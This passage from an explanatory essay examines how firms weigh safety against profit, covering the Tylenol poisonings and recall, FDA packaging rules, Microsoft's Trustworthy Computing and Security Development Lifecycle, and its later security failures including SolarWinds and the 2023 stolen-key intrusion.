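The government also depends on Boeing. Boeing (2026) announced in its third-quarter results that the US Navy had chosen it to build a new fighter aircraft. A criminal conviction could have put Boeing's military contracts at risk, so a severe punishment could have hurt the government too.

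The FAA could still limit Boeing's sales directly, as it did when it capped production after the door-plug failure. The cap gave Boeing a strong reason to fix its factories, since it could not sell more planes until the FAA was satisfied. But fewer new Boeings meant longer waits for aircraft, including for airlines that might have preferred to buy from Airbus.

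## How did Tylenol recover after the 1982 poisonings?

In late September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that contained cyanide. Tylenol's sales fell by 80%. Customers could switch to another painkiller on the same shelf, unlike airlines that lost faith in Boeing and had to wait years for an Airbus. Yet within about a year, Tylenol had won back most of its market share.

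McNeil Consumer Products, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson (J&J), made the capsules. The poisoned bottles came from two factories, in Pennsylvania and Texas, so investigators doubted that the cyanide had got in during production. They concluded that someone had added it after the bottles reached the shops. This would have been easy, because the two halves of a capsule pull apart. Lawyers for the victims' families practised emptying and reassembling the capsules, and most could do it in about 30 seconds. The police have never charged anyone with the murders.

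J&J had an unusual amount to lose because Tylenol's profits depended heavily on its reputation. Any drug company can make acetaminophen (also called paracetamol), Tylenol's only active ingredient, so customers who paid extra for Tylenol were mostly paying for a name they trusted. *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982) estimated that the brand brought in about 7% of J&J's sales but 15 to 20% of its profits.

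### A slower recall than the legend

J&J took five days to pull Tylenol from shops nationwide, though in the popular version of the story it put safety first and did so immediately. The company first recalled about 93,000 bottles from one batch and then 171,000 from another, together less than 1% of the 31 million bottles in the national recall of 5 October. By then Chicago's mayor had banned the sale of Tylenol in the city. O'Dwyer's *NYT Foster Obit Repeats Tylenol PR Myths* (2013), a hostile article in the public relations trade press, says that almost every American shop had also cleared its shelves by then.

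Accounts differ on who wanted the recall. J&J's chairman, James Burke, told Moore that he had begun to argue for one, but that the FBI thought it would encourage the killer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought it would spread alarm. He said the FDA changed its mind after someone apparently put strychnine in Tylenol capsules in California. But a Chicago Tribune investigation carried by Windy City Word says the FDA had been pushing for a national recall of Extra-Strength capsules. Illinois's attorney general, Tyrone Fahner, also remembered asking Burke to take all his products off the shelves. Burke gave his account while he was trying to relaunch the brand, and Fahner gave his forty years later. Neither mentions an order, so the recall was probably voluntary, though J&J was under heavy pressure.

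The recall cost about $100 million before tax, mostly to buy bottles back and ship them for disposal. Johnson & Johnson also offered to exchange capsules for tablets, which are much harder to poison.

Estimates of Tylenol's market share differ, partly because writers start from different figures. Chicago Sun-Times reporter Behof (1982) put it at 37% before the poisonings, while TIME's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) put it at 35%. TIME's *A Hard Decision to Swallow* (1986) gives a figure for 1985.

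| Date | Share of the painkiller market | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Before the poisonings | 35% | Moore, TIME |
| Before the poisonings | 37% | Behof, Windy City Word |
| Low point, late 1982 | About 7% | TIME, Windy City Word |
| Autumn 1983 | 29 to 30% | TIME, Windy City Word |
| 1985 | 34% | TIME |

### Three seals for 2.4 cents

J&J unveiled a new package on 11 November 1982, 43 days after the first deaths. It had three barriers, and anyone who wanted to reach the capsules had to break them all:

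- Glue held down the flaps of the outer box, so opening the box tore it.
- A tight plastic band covered the cap and neck of the bottle, so nobody could unscrew the cap without tearing the band.
- A foil seal under the cap closed the mouth of the bottle.

A label told customers not to use the capsules if the seals were broken. The seals could not stop a determined poisoner, but they let customers check in a few seconds whether someone had opened a bottle, something they had no way to do before.

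The new packaging cost an estimated 2.4 cents per package. At that price, J&J could have sealed all 31 million recalled bottles for about $744,000, less than 1% of what the recall cost. The company already sold Tylenol to hospitals in tamper-evident packs. Before the murders, it had also received nearly 300 complaints about tampering, mix-ups or contamination, according to records that the families' lawyers obtained. David Collins, McNeil's chairman at the time, said the company had considered seals for years but had not foreseen such a crime. Customers had not asked for seals, so even a cheap safety improvement seemed to offer little return.

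The FDA published a rule on tamper-resistant packaging on 5 November, six days before J&J showed its design. The Christian Science Monitor's *US revises package rules for over-the-counter drugs* reports that the drug industry supported the rule. FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) explains that the rule required most non-prescription medicines to have at least one feature that showed tampering, and was fully in force by February 1984. J&J used three such features and expected to have the new packages in most shops by 1 January 1983.

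For up to 13 months, stores could sell sealed bottles of Tylenol beside unsealed rival products. J&J gained more from this than a competitor would have, because its customers were the most frightened. The rule also made it less risky to go first, since rivals could not save money for long by leaving seals out. Once every maker used seals, they no longer gave customers a reason to choose Tylenol, but many customers had already come back.

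### Why customers came back

Besides adding the seals, J&J gave away 80 million coupons worth $2.50 each. A jar of 100 Extra-Strength capsules cost about $5.50, so a coupon paid for nearly half of it, or most of a smaller bottle. Burke expected the coupons and free replacements to cost $30 million to $40 million. That would cover at most 16 million coupons, a fifth of those issued, but it would still have meant millions of people trying Tylenol again at a steep discount.

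The company's 2,250 sales representatives had made a million calls on doctors and pharmacists by the end of the year. The company also ran television advertisements in which customers said they trusted Tylenol, and Burke appeared on the talk show *Donahue* and the news programme *60 Minutes*. These efforts all ran nationwide within a few months, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the recovery.

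Soon after the deaths, 87% of Tylenol users surveyed said they understood that the maker was not to blame, but 61% said they were unlikely to buy the capsules again. Half said the same about the tablets, which nobody had poisoned, so people were avoiding the name as well as the capsules. In a later company survey, 75% of regular customers said they would buy Tylenol in a tamper-resistant package. The seals may have won some of them over, but the panic was also fading. McNeil's president, Joseph Chiesa, also warned that surveys measure attitudes, not behaviour.

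Sales by type of pill suggest that the seals don't fully explain Tylenol's recovery. Capsules made up roughly 35 to 40% of the Tylenol line before the poisonings and about 30% of sales in 1985. Given the market shares above, capsules fell from 12–14% of the whole painkiller market to about 10%, while the share held by other forms of Tylenol grew slightly. These figures may not be quite comparable, but customers seem to have come back to the brand more fully than to the capsules.

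Customers' loyalty from before the crisis probably mattered a great deal. Regular Tylenol users had often first taken it in hospital or on a doctor's advice, and in J&J's surveys they were much more willing to return than occasional users. Encaprin, an aspirin capsule that Procter & Gamble launched in 1984, had not had time to win many committed customers when someone falsely claimed to have poisoned it two years later. Its sales never recovered, even though federal rules already required tamper-resistant packaging.

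### What investors thought the name had lost

*The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital* (Mitchell, 1989) used an event study to estimate how much the poisonings damaged the Tylenol brand. J&J's shareholders lost far more than direct costs and industry-wide losses could explain. Mitchell took this as support for Klein and Leffler's theory of brand names.

J&J's share price dropped by about $7 within days, which would have taken roughly $1.3 billion off the company's value, or about 26 times the $50 million after-tax cost of the recall. This estimate assumes that the recall explains the whole 27-cent fall in J&J's quarterly earnings per share, which implies that the company had about 185 million shares.

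By mid-November Burke could say that the share price was back above its level before the deaths, but it had lost ground relative to the market, which had risen sharply. According to the Associated Press report *Tylenol scare causes run on other products* (Oregon Daily Emerald, 1982), the Dow Jones index gained 11.8% in the first twelve days alone. American Home Products, which made the rival brand Anacin-3 and was running its factories round the clock to meet demand, gained only slightly more, at 13.8%.

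J&J bore the losses even though most customers did not blame it. Buyers left Tylenol because they were afraid, not because J&J had cheated them, so a company with a valuable name has a reason to guard against other people's crimes as well as its own mistakes. Mitchell found the same pattern in later poisonings. Only the 1986 Tylenol case caused significant stock-market losses, and the other brands had been much less popular beforehand.

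Saving the name was also good business. J&J spent an estimated $300 million on the recall and relaunch, and Tylenol's 1985 sales were about $525 million. Burke called restoring the brand a "moral imperative as well as good business".

### The capsules that came back

J&J could have removed most of the danger in 1982 by selling only tablets. But an Extra-Strength capsule sold for about a penny more than a tablet, and many people found capsules easier to swallow or wrongly believed they worked better. If J&J alone had given up capsules, it would have lost those customers to rivals. The safer choice looked less profitable, and the company relaunched the capsules.

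In February 1986, Diane Elsroth, aged 23, died in Yonkers, New York, after taking cyanide in Extra-Strength Tylenol from a newly opened, triple-sealed bottle. Detectives found that they could remove the seals and put them back with a soldering iron, with no visible difference. A federal analysis suggested that the killer had instead tampered with the bottle through its base.

J&J again started with a local recall, according to the drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet, and the FDA then warned people nationwide not to take the capsules. Later that month J&J stopped selling non-prescription medicines in capsules, at a cost of up to $150 million. It urged customers to buy caplets, the capsule-shaped solid tablets it had made since 1983. Burke said he wished the company had never gone back to capsules, and Elsroth's mother called the decision to drop them "three years too late".

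Most competitors refused to follow. Bristol-Myers kept its Excedrin capsules until that summer, when a woman in Washington State murdered her husband with poisoned capsules and a stranger also died. Pink Sheet's *BRISTOLMYERS DISCONTINUING OTC CAPSULE BUSINESS WITH PLANS TO INTRODUCE NEW CAPLET DOSAGES* reports that the FDA still seemed inclined to leave the choice to manufacturers.

In 1989 the FDA tightened its rules, requiring two tamper-resistant features on packages of two-piece capsules unless the maker had sealed the capsules. Two more people died in 1991 from poisoned Sudafed capsules, whose packaging met the rules and was obviously damaged. Seals protect only people who look at them, and the FDA later replaced the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident" to make that clearer. It considered banning two-piece capsules but decided that some patients and drugs needed them. FDA (1998)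 instead required makers to seal the capsules by November 1999.

### Overdoses and later recalls

Seals don't prevent overdoses, which are a more common danger of Tylenol than tampering. Too much acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol, can destroy the liver, and accidental overdoses of it kill more Americans in a typical year than the Chicago poisoner did. Some victims take two products without realising that both contain the drug. These deaths happen one at a time, and the public can easily blame the patient, so they rarely drive customers away from the brand.

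Warning people about overdoses could also reduce sales. J&J could advertise its seals as protection against a criminal, but customers who read a prominent liver warning would learn that the medicine itself could kill them. Such a warning would have been especially awkward for Tylenol, which McNeil had promoted since 1960 as an alternative for people who had side effects from aspirin.

An FDA advisory panel recommended a liver warning in 1977, but the agency did not require one until 2009. J&J changed its labels when the FDA advised makers to give parents clearer warnings about children's doses, and in 2011 McNeil cut the maximum daily dose on Extra-Strength Tylenol from eight pills to six. The FDA deserves much of the blame for the delay, but the company acted with far less urgency than it had after the 1982 poisonings, when it produced a new package in 43 days.

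J&J handled later quality problems much less well. In January 2010, McNeil recalled Tylenol and other medicines that had caused discomfort but no deaths. An FDA spokesman called the company's first response unsatisfactory and said the agency had "repeatedly pressed" it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *With Tylenol recall 2010, a corporate icon stumbles* (2010). That April, McNeil recalled 43 children's medicines after inspectors found manufacturing deficiencies at its plant in Fort Washington, Pennsylvania.

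How J&J made decisions in 1982 may help explain the difference. It normally left its subsidiaries to handle their own problems, but Burke took charge of the Tylenol crisis himself. He recalled struggling to convince McNeil's managers that the parent company did not care what the solution cost.

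## What did Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing achieve?

Bill Gates, like James Burke at Johnson & Johnson, took charge of a safety problem himself. On 15 January 2002 Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent every employee a memo that made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority. He meant computing as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water and the telephone. Microsoft's products fell far short of that standard, and two attacks in 2001 had made customers notice.

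### The worms of 2001

In July 2001, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) called Code Red began attacking Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's software for running websites. It infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. On 18 September a second worm, Nimda, began spreading through IIS, e-mail attachments and web pages. The security mailing list Bugtraq (2001) reported that Nimda's traffic also slowed networks, so it harmed people who had never bought anything from Microsoft.

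The worms exploited flaws that Microsoft had patched long before, but many customers had not installed the fixes. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought it was too much to ask customers to keep up when patches for IIS arrived "almost weekly". Bekker (2001), in *Gartner*, reports that he advised companies hit by both worms to look into rival web servers immediately. The Register's *Ditch Microsoft IIS now, says Gartner* (2001) adds that Gartner recommended holding off on .NET products that relied on IIS until Microsoft had completely rewritten it.

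That advice threatened Microsoft's wider strategy as well as its web server. The company had built its strategy around .NET, a soon-to-launch set of tools and services for software that works over the internet. In the memo, printed in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), Gates wrote that without trustworthy computing, people would not be willing or able to use the company's other work. When staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security".

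Christopher Budd, who joined Microsoft's security response team in 2001, recalls in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* that the team belonged to a marketing group before the memo. At the time, product teams often resisted fixing a flaw, arguing that nobody had found it yet. Budd says the memo ended that resistance.

### Two months without new code

In February 2002 Microsoft stopped developing Windows so that its engineers could search the code for security flaws. The .NET team had done the same a few months earlier, but SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Untold Story Behind Security Development Lifecycle* quotes a manager saying that people at first thought it "a ridiculous idea" for Windows. The engineers were trained first, and Neowin's *Microsoft briefly stopped Windows development in February 2002 to focus on security* describes them filling a 950-seat room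 twice a day for five days.

Gates told customers in an e-mail that July that the halt had involved more than 8,500 engineers, cost over $100 million and taken nearly twice the planned 30 days (archived by a Linux users' group, KCLUG, 2002). Two months of work by 8,500 people is about 1,400 years of engineering time. Microsoft later gave higher figures on two web pages promoting the new Windows Server 2003. It cited 11,000 engineers and ten weeks on the first (Microsoft, 2003), and nine days later it said on the second that it had spent more than $200 million training over 13,000 people (Microsoft, 2003).

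Microsoft could easily afford what it spent on security. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) notes that the company had just reported a quarterly profit of more than $1.5 billion. The lost time may have hurt the company more. Microsoft had hoped to release its new server by the end of 2001 and had already postponed it once before the security work delayed it again, according to eWeek's *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server*. The server went on sale in April 2003.

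### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft then turned its emergency measures into a routine process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which its senior managers approved in 2004. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the steps, which are compulsory for software that handles personal data, connects to a network or is meant for use in organisations. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) puts the share of Microsoft's products covered at about 90%.

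Everyone who develops software at Microsoft takes security training each year, because few graduates have learned to write secure code. At the start of a project, a central security team assigns the product team an adviser, called a "security buddy", who stays with them until release.

During design, the product team lists every part of the software that an attacker could reach. It then builds a threat model, writing down what needs protecting, how someone could attack it, how likely and harmful each attack would be, and what would prevent it.

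Suppose a team is building a file server that lets people upload documents through a web page. Its threat model might look like this:

| Threat | Chance per year | Harm | Expected harm per year | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker uploads a file with an overlong name, which makes the server run the attacker's code | 20% | $500,000 | $100,000 | Check the length of every name |
| An attacker guesses the administrator's password | 5% | $500,000 | $25,000 | Lock the account after five wrong guesses |
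| An eavesdropper reads a document on its way to the server | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 | Encrypt the connection |

The overlong file name is the most serious threat, so reviewers and testers spend most of their time on the code that reads file names. They may still miss a flaw, so the team plans for that too. If the upload program can open only the uploaded files, an attacker who takes it over might do $50,000 of harm instead of $500,000, which cuts the expected harm from $100,000 to $10,000. If only one customer in ten needs uploads, leaving the feature off by default protects the other nine even if nobody finds the flaw.

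In Windows Server 2003, Microsoft turned off more than 20 services by default or reduced what they could do. Customers now had to switch on IIS, Microsoft's web server software, themselves. The Code Red worm had attacked IIS on many computers that nobody was using as web servers. Microsoft wanted to remove some old features, but customers still depended on them, so it only disabled them.

Engineers use tools to scan for common mistakes as they write the code. One such mistake is the buffer overrun, in which a program writes more data than it has set aside space for, and the excess can run as an attacker's instructions. Microsoft ran one of these scanning tools across all of Windows every couple of weeks. Testers also feed a program malformed data to see if it breaks, a method called "fuzzing". Neither method finds everything, so developers read the most exposed code themselves.

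Once the software is complete enough for customers to try, the product team holds a "security push", a period of extra review and testing that includes code carried over from earlier versions. Lipner and Howard admit that the timing was accidental at first, because Windows Server 2003 had already reached this stage in early 2002. Microsoft kept the timing because it lets reviewers examine the finished product.

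The Final Security Review took place two to six months before the software was finished. The central security team, independent of the product team, re-examined bugs that the product team had dismissed as harmless and checked whether newly reported flaws in similar software also applied. For major products, it also tried to break into the software. No product covered by the SDL could ship without this review. If the reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the product team was supposed to redo the earlier step that had missed them, which could delay the release. But the reviewers were Microsoft employees, working for the same top managers who wanted products to ship.

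Lipner and Howard consider threat modelling the most valuable step, and Microsoft said this step uncovered half of all the bugs found during the Windows security push. They rate attempts to break into the software much lower, and argue that if these attempts reveal many flaws in the final review, the earlier steps have failed.

### Fewer bulletins

Microsoft measured its progress by counting security bulletins, the notices it publishes when it fixes a flaw. Michael Howard, who co-wrote the SDL paper, gave the main results on a Microsoft blog in 2004.

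| Product | Period | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server, then Windows Server 2003 (critical or important only) | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, a database | 15 months before and after an update | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, an e-mail server | 21 months before and after an update | 7 | 1 |

The Windows result is too uneven to be explained by luck. If the two versions were equally flawed and each bulletin were equally likely to come from either one, a split as uneven as 40 to 9 would occur less than once in 100,000 times. Naraine reports a later comparison with a smaller improvement, from 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 to 24 for Windows Server 2003. That is a fall of 61%, compared with 78% in the earlier count.

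Critics questioned what Microsoft was counting. Microsoft had no "important" rating when it released Windows 2000, so it later re-rated the old bulletins itself. In Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count*, Howard insisted there was "no trickery", though he gave the period as 292 days instead of 320. Russ Cooper, editor of a Windows security mailing list, pointed out that Microsoft also fixed some flaws in larger updates without publishing a bulletin (Enterprise Systems Journal's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress*). A single patch could also cover many flaws, and one for IIS contained about a dozen fixes.

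Bulletin counts also depend on how hard people look for flaws. More researchers and criminals were probably looking in 2003 than in 2000, so the count probably understates the improvement.

Across all its products, Microsoft issued 100 bulletins in 2000, 60 in 2001, 72 in 2002, 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004. The 2004 total was 38% lower than in 2002 but only 25% lower than in 2001, the year before the memo. Customers were still running a lot of older software that had never been through the new process.

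The record of IIS, Microsoft's web server, is more convincing. Microsoft redesigned it after Gartner told companies to consider abandoning it. In the new version's first two years, Microsoft issued one security bulletin for it, which concerned a component that was off by default.

### Slammer, Blaster and the delay to Vista

On 25 January 2003, a year after the memo, a worm called Slammer spread through SQL Server. Cherry (2003), in *Slammer Worm*, worried that each Microsoft product team might need its own crisis before it changed. Another worm, Blaster, struck Windows that summer. Budd says these two worms did even more damage than those of 2001.

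Microsoft responded with Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP released in August 2004. In *Programming Windows*, the people who worked on it recall that the original plan was quite different. The finished update turned on by default a firewall, which blocks unwanted connections. To complete it, Microsoft took engineers from the next version of Windows, later named Vista. This was one reason Vista did not reach consumers until January 2007, more than five years after XP. Directions on Microsoft (2002) had warned that service packs and coding halts would slow major releases.

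Service Pack 2 is probably the best evidence that Gates meant what he wrote, since Microsoft delayed a paid product to finish a free update. USENIX's *Musings* (2020) is harsher about the whole programme: "It didn't work." It concedes that worms became less of a problem, but says users still had to install patches frequently. No large software company has succeeded by that standard, and Lipner and Howard never expected to remove every flaw.

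### Schneier and Shostack's tests

Within days of the memo, the security experts Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack proposed a stricter way to judge Microsoft. In *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002), they listed changes that outsiders could check.

| What they asked for | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|
| E-mail programs that do not run scripts | Outlook blocked unsafe attachments |
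| Unneeded features left out of the default installation | Turned many off, but still installed some |
| Servers that run with few privileges | Did this for the new IIS |
| No automatic updates until they are secure and reliable | Expanded its online update services |
| Published designs, and ideally source code | Published its security methods and licensed source code to some partners |
| An independent body to assess reported flaws | Kept assessment in-house |

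Microsoft did best on changes to the product and worst on changes that would have let outsiders check its work. Car buyers could compare crash-test results from organizations that did not make cars, but Microsoft's customers relied mainly on the company's own counts of security bulletins for evidence that its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) worked. Microsoft was probably right to ignore the advice on automatic updates, because Code Red and Nimda had spread through computers whose owners had not installed patches.

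### Did customers make Microsoft pay?

Few customers followed Gartner's advice. Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, found that after Code Red about 150,000 IIS sites on 80,000 internet addresses had disappeared, but only 2,000 of those addresses had reappeared with a rival server (Computerworld New Zealand's *Survey*). In October 2001, 131,417 sites, about 1.4% of the 9.6 million sites on Microsoft servers, switched to a rival, mostly to Apache, a free web server.

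Netcraft (2001) put Microsoft's share of all sites at 28.99% in October 2001, and *The October 2002 Netcraft Web Server Survey* (Prettejohn, 2002) put it at 28.89% a year later. The number of active IIS sites fell in late 2001, but mainly because one large host had begun charging for pages that had been free. Site counts are also a poor guide to Microsoft's income, since one hosting company can move thousands of small sites at once.

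Most buyers complained about IIS but kept using it. Pescatore later told Baseline that switching was far too expensive for 90% of organisations. Rewriting a complex application for another server could cost $200,000. A network director at Cornell University said it could not leave IIS because its course-registration and alumni systems depended on it. One systems integrator disagreed, having moved its own site for $1,500 and a few days' work. But Microsoft's three main rivals could name only one customer who had left and would say so publicly.

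Some customers may have postponed purchases because of security concerns. In the quarter when the Blaster worm spread, Microsoft's unearned revenue, mostly money from multi-year contracts that it had not yet counted as income, fell by $768 million, compared with a forecast fall of $200 million to $300 million. Its finance chief, John Connors, said that security concerns had distracted both customers and sales staff, according to CRN's *Microsoft CFO Says Security Concerns, Channel Reorg Hurt Quarter*. But he also blamed an optimistic forecast, weak corporate spending and a reorganisation. *Microsoft results could show weakness in license plans* quoted analysts who suspected that customers disliked Microsoft's subscription contracts, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall was due to Blaster.

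Investors reacted to security flaws, at least briefly. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) is an event study of 146 announcements about 18 companies between 1999 and 2004. On the day of an announcement, the company's shares fell by an average of 0.63% relative to the market. Microsoft's average loss was about $920 million. If that loss lasted, preventing one announcement would have paid for the whole development halt several times over.

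But Microsoft accounted for more than 40% of the announcements, so its losses would add up to over $50 billion in about five years. That is hard to believe when so few customers were leaving. Over periods of three days or more, the average fall was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A company's shares also fell about 0.8 percentage points further when it had no patch ready, which gave companies a reason to fix flaws quickly as well as to write secure code.

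Telang and Wattal also describe what a flaw costs its maker:

cost to the maker = cost of the patch + λ × losses to customers

Here λ is the share of customers' losses that the maker bears through lost sales, a damaged reputation or legal claims. One estimate put the damage from Code Red at $2.1 billion. If λ was 1%, Microsoft lost $21 million, much less than the $100 million it spent on the halt. If λ was 5%, it lost $105 million, so preventing one such worm would have paid for the halt. Software licences that limited the maker's liability and high switching costs that discouraged customers from leaving both kept λ low.

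Microsoft could also save money by fixing flaws early. Telang and Wattal cite estimates that a security fix costs $2,000 to $9,000 during testing and four to eight times as much after release. On those estimates, each flaw caught early would save $6,000 to $63,000, so Microsoft had to catch about 1,600 to 17,000 flaws during the halt for it to pay for itself. Lipner and Howard say the benefits of the SDL, such as fewer patches and happier customers, outweighed its costs, but they give no financial accounts to support this.

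Microsoft therefore seems to have acted more out of fear of future losses than in response to past ones. It was asking companies to build their businesses on .NET, and even customers who were stuck with an old web server could refuse to adopt it.

Customers did leave when switching was easy. Nearly 8 million people downloaded the rival browser Firefox between September and November 2004, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Internet Explorer was losing users because of its many flaws. But Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away, so it lost no sales when users switched.

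## Why did Microsoft's security commitment weaken?

In September 2014 Microsoft broke up the group that ran Trustworthy Computing. Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014) reports that the breakup was part of a round of about 18,000 job cuts, the largest in the company's history. Microsoft didn't disclose how many of the group's staff lost their jobs, but it split the rest between its cloud engineering division and its legal department.

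*How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014) reported that some security experts worried Microsoft was giving security less weight. Scott Charney, who led the group, denied this was happening in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014) and said he had designed the changes himself. He argued that the old process suited boxed software released every three years, but cloud services change constantly, so security staff needed to work alongside the engineers who built them. His team remained responsible for the SDL across the company.

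The breakup was probably not the main cause of the decline, though it is a convenient date for it. Some of the weaknesses that hackers later used were much older, and others came from decisions Microsoft made as late as 2021. The decline was also uneven. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the Windows team, which had gone through the coding halt of 2002, still did well compared with the rest of the company. But the reorganisation did put many security specialists in a division under heavy pressure to catch up with Amazon.

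### The race with Amazon

Satya Nadella became chief executive in 2014 and staked Microsoft's future on Azure, its cloud business, which was far behind Amazon's. In a 2024 investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, former employees said that product managers' pay depended on releasing new features that brought in revenue. Nate Warfield, who joined Microsoft's Security Response Center in 2016, said that people won promotions for launching something new in Azure, but not for fixing many security bugs.

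The Response Center decides which reported flaws Microsoft needs to fix. It received hundreds or thousands of reports a month and was always short of staff. Dustin Childs, who also worked there, said that as a result, staff learned to look for reasons not to fix a flaw. They often told researchers that the next version of the product, which could be years away, would fix the problem. They also often said that the flaw did not cross a "security boundary", a term that had no formal definition at the time. Former employees said that the center gradually lost the influence it had gained from Gates's 2002 memo.

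Klein and Leffler's reasoning implies that a growing business has more reason to guard its reputation, but only if its customers can leave. Nick DiCola, a former Microsoft manager, told ProPublica that customers in new markets like the cloud tend to buy a product "forever", so product teams would do whatever it took to win them first. A feature that wins such a customer may bring years of profit, while better security adds little profit if the customer would have stayed anyway.

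### Andrew Harris's warning

In 2016 Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer who responded to attacks on the company's most sensitive customers, was investigating a break-in at an American technology company when he found a weakness in a Microsoft program. The program let people sign in once and then use nearly all their work software. A hacker who had already broken into an organisation's own servers could use it to forge proof of identity and enter the organisation's cloud accounts as any employee. The forged sign-ins looked genuine, so they left little trace.

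The Response Center declined to act, because a hacker would have to break into a server first. Harris then went to the managers of the product. He proposed telling customers to turn off single sign-on until Microsoft had a permanent solution, which meant that people would have to sign in a second time to reach the cloud. By his account, the managers agreed that the problem was serious but raised several objections:

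- A public warning would tell attackers about the weakness.
- Federal employees had to sign in with smart cards, which would no longer work for cloud services.
- Admitting the flaw could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars.
- Okta, a rival maker of sign-in software, made its users sign in twice, and Microsoft was using single sign-on to beat it.

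The smart-card problem was real, and the fear of alerting attackers was reasonable until November 2017, when the security firm CyberArk published a description of the attack. Neither objection prevented Microsoft from warning its most exposed customers privately. The other two objections were commercial, and Harris recalled a manager telling him that the refusal was a business decision, not a technical one.

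Suppose a warning would have cut Microsoft's chance of winning a contract worth $1 billion in profit by 10 percentage points, an expected cost of $100 million. If an attack that customers blamed on Microsoft would have cost it $500 million in lost business, keeping quiet would have been cheaper unless the chance of such an attack was above 20%. This calculation leaves out the harm to customers.

Harris personally warned the New York Police Department, which turned the feature off. He left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, news broke that Russian hackers had broken into companies and federal agencies, many of them through tampered updates to software from a company called SolarWinds. Once inside, they used the weakness Harris had reported to steal data from several agencies, including the one that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off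 single sign-on, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It said that it had reviewed the issue several times and that its assessment matched the industry consensus. Other security researchers were dismissive when CyberArk first described the weakness to them, which partly supports Microsoft's account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in 2021 that the hackers had used this technique in only 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified. When a congressman asked him in 2024 whether Microsoft had known of the weakness before CyberArk's article, as Harris said, Smith replied that he had not yet read ProPublica's story (ProPublica).

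Harris now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft, so he has some interest in the story. But three people who worked with him remembered him complaining at the time, and a police official confirmed the warning.

The commercial bet seems to have paid off. Microsoft won part of the Pentagon's cloud business, along with Amazon, Google and Oracle. Its share price rose 106% between the discovery of the SolarWinds attack and June 2024, largely because of Azure and artificial intelligence.

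### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, investigated the attack. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it.

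When someone signs in to an online service, the service issues a token, which is data that works like a temporary pass. It signs the token with a secret key so that its other systems can check that it is genuine. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016. By the end of the review, Microsoft still did not know how they got it.

Companies limit this danger by regularly replacing, or rotating, their keys so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated rotation for business accounts, but staff still rotated consumer keys by hand. In 2021, after manual rotation led to a major cloud outage, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys. It had planned to retire the 2016 key that March but did not, and no system warned staff that the key was getting old. A separate software flaw let consumer keys open business accounts too. With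 the old key, the hackers could enter practically any mailbox on Microsoft's email service.

Stopping key rotation made the service more reliable and less secure. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it. A careful spy may then use it for weeks before anyone finds out.

According to the Board, all the other big cloud companies had worked to protect their sign-in systems after hackers attacked Google and more than two dozen other companies in 2009. Google kept a record of the tokens it issued, where possible, so it could reject one it had never issued. Amazon tied each signature to a single action, and Oracle gave each customer separate keys. Microsoft used one key to sign the tokens of all its consumer accounts. The Board relied on these rivals' descriptions of their own systems, and they had an incentive to make a good impression.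 But it found that each protection it recommended was already in use by at least one major provider, so Microsoft would have struggled to argue that they were impractical.

The Board also criticised what Microsoft told its customers. In September 2023 the company published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained the key, but soon realised it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation. It admitted this to the Board in November but corrected the public statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions. Until then, customers judging the safety of Microsoft's cloud believed the company had found the cause.

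The Board judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said the company had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. It quoted Gates's 2002 memo and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos".

### Was the cloud a different problem?

Charney was right that the SDL was a poor fit for the cloud. Its final review came before a product's release, but a cloud service never has a finished version. Checking code also doesn't remove the many risks that come from how a company runs the service, such as how it manages its cryptographic keys.

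Still, this explains only part of what went wrong. The weakness Harris found was in software that customers ran on their own servers, the kind of product the SDL was designed for. The flaw that let consumer keys open business mailboxes was a design mistake, which threat modelling is meant to catch. The cloud even made security easier in one respect. The worms of 2001 spread because customers had not installed Microsoft's patches, but in 2023 Microsoft itself closed the hole for every customer within three weeks of learning about the intrusion.

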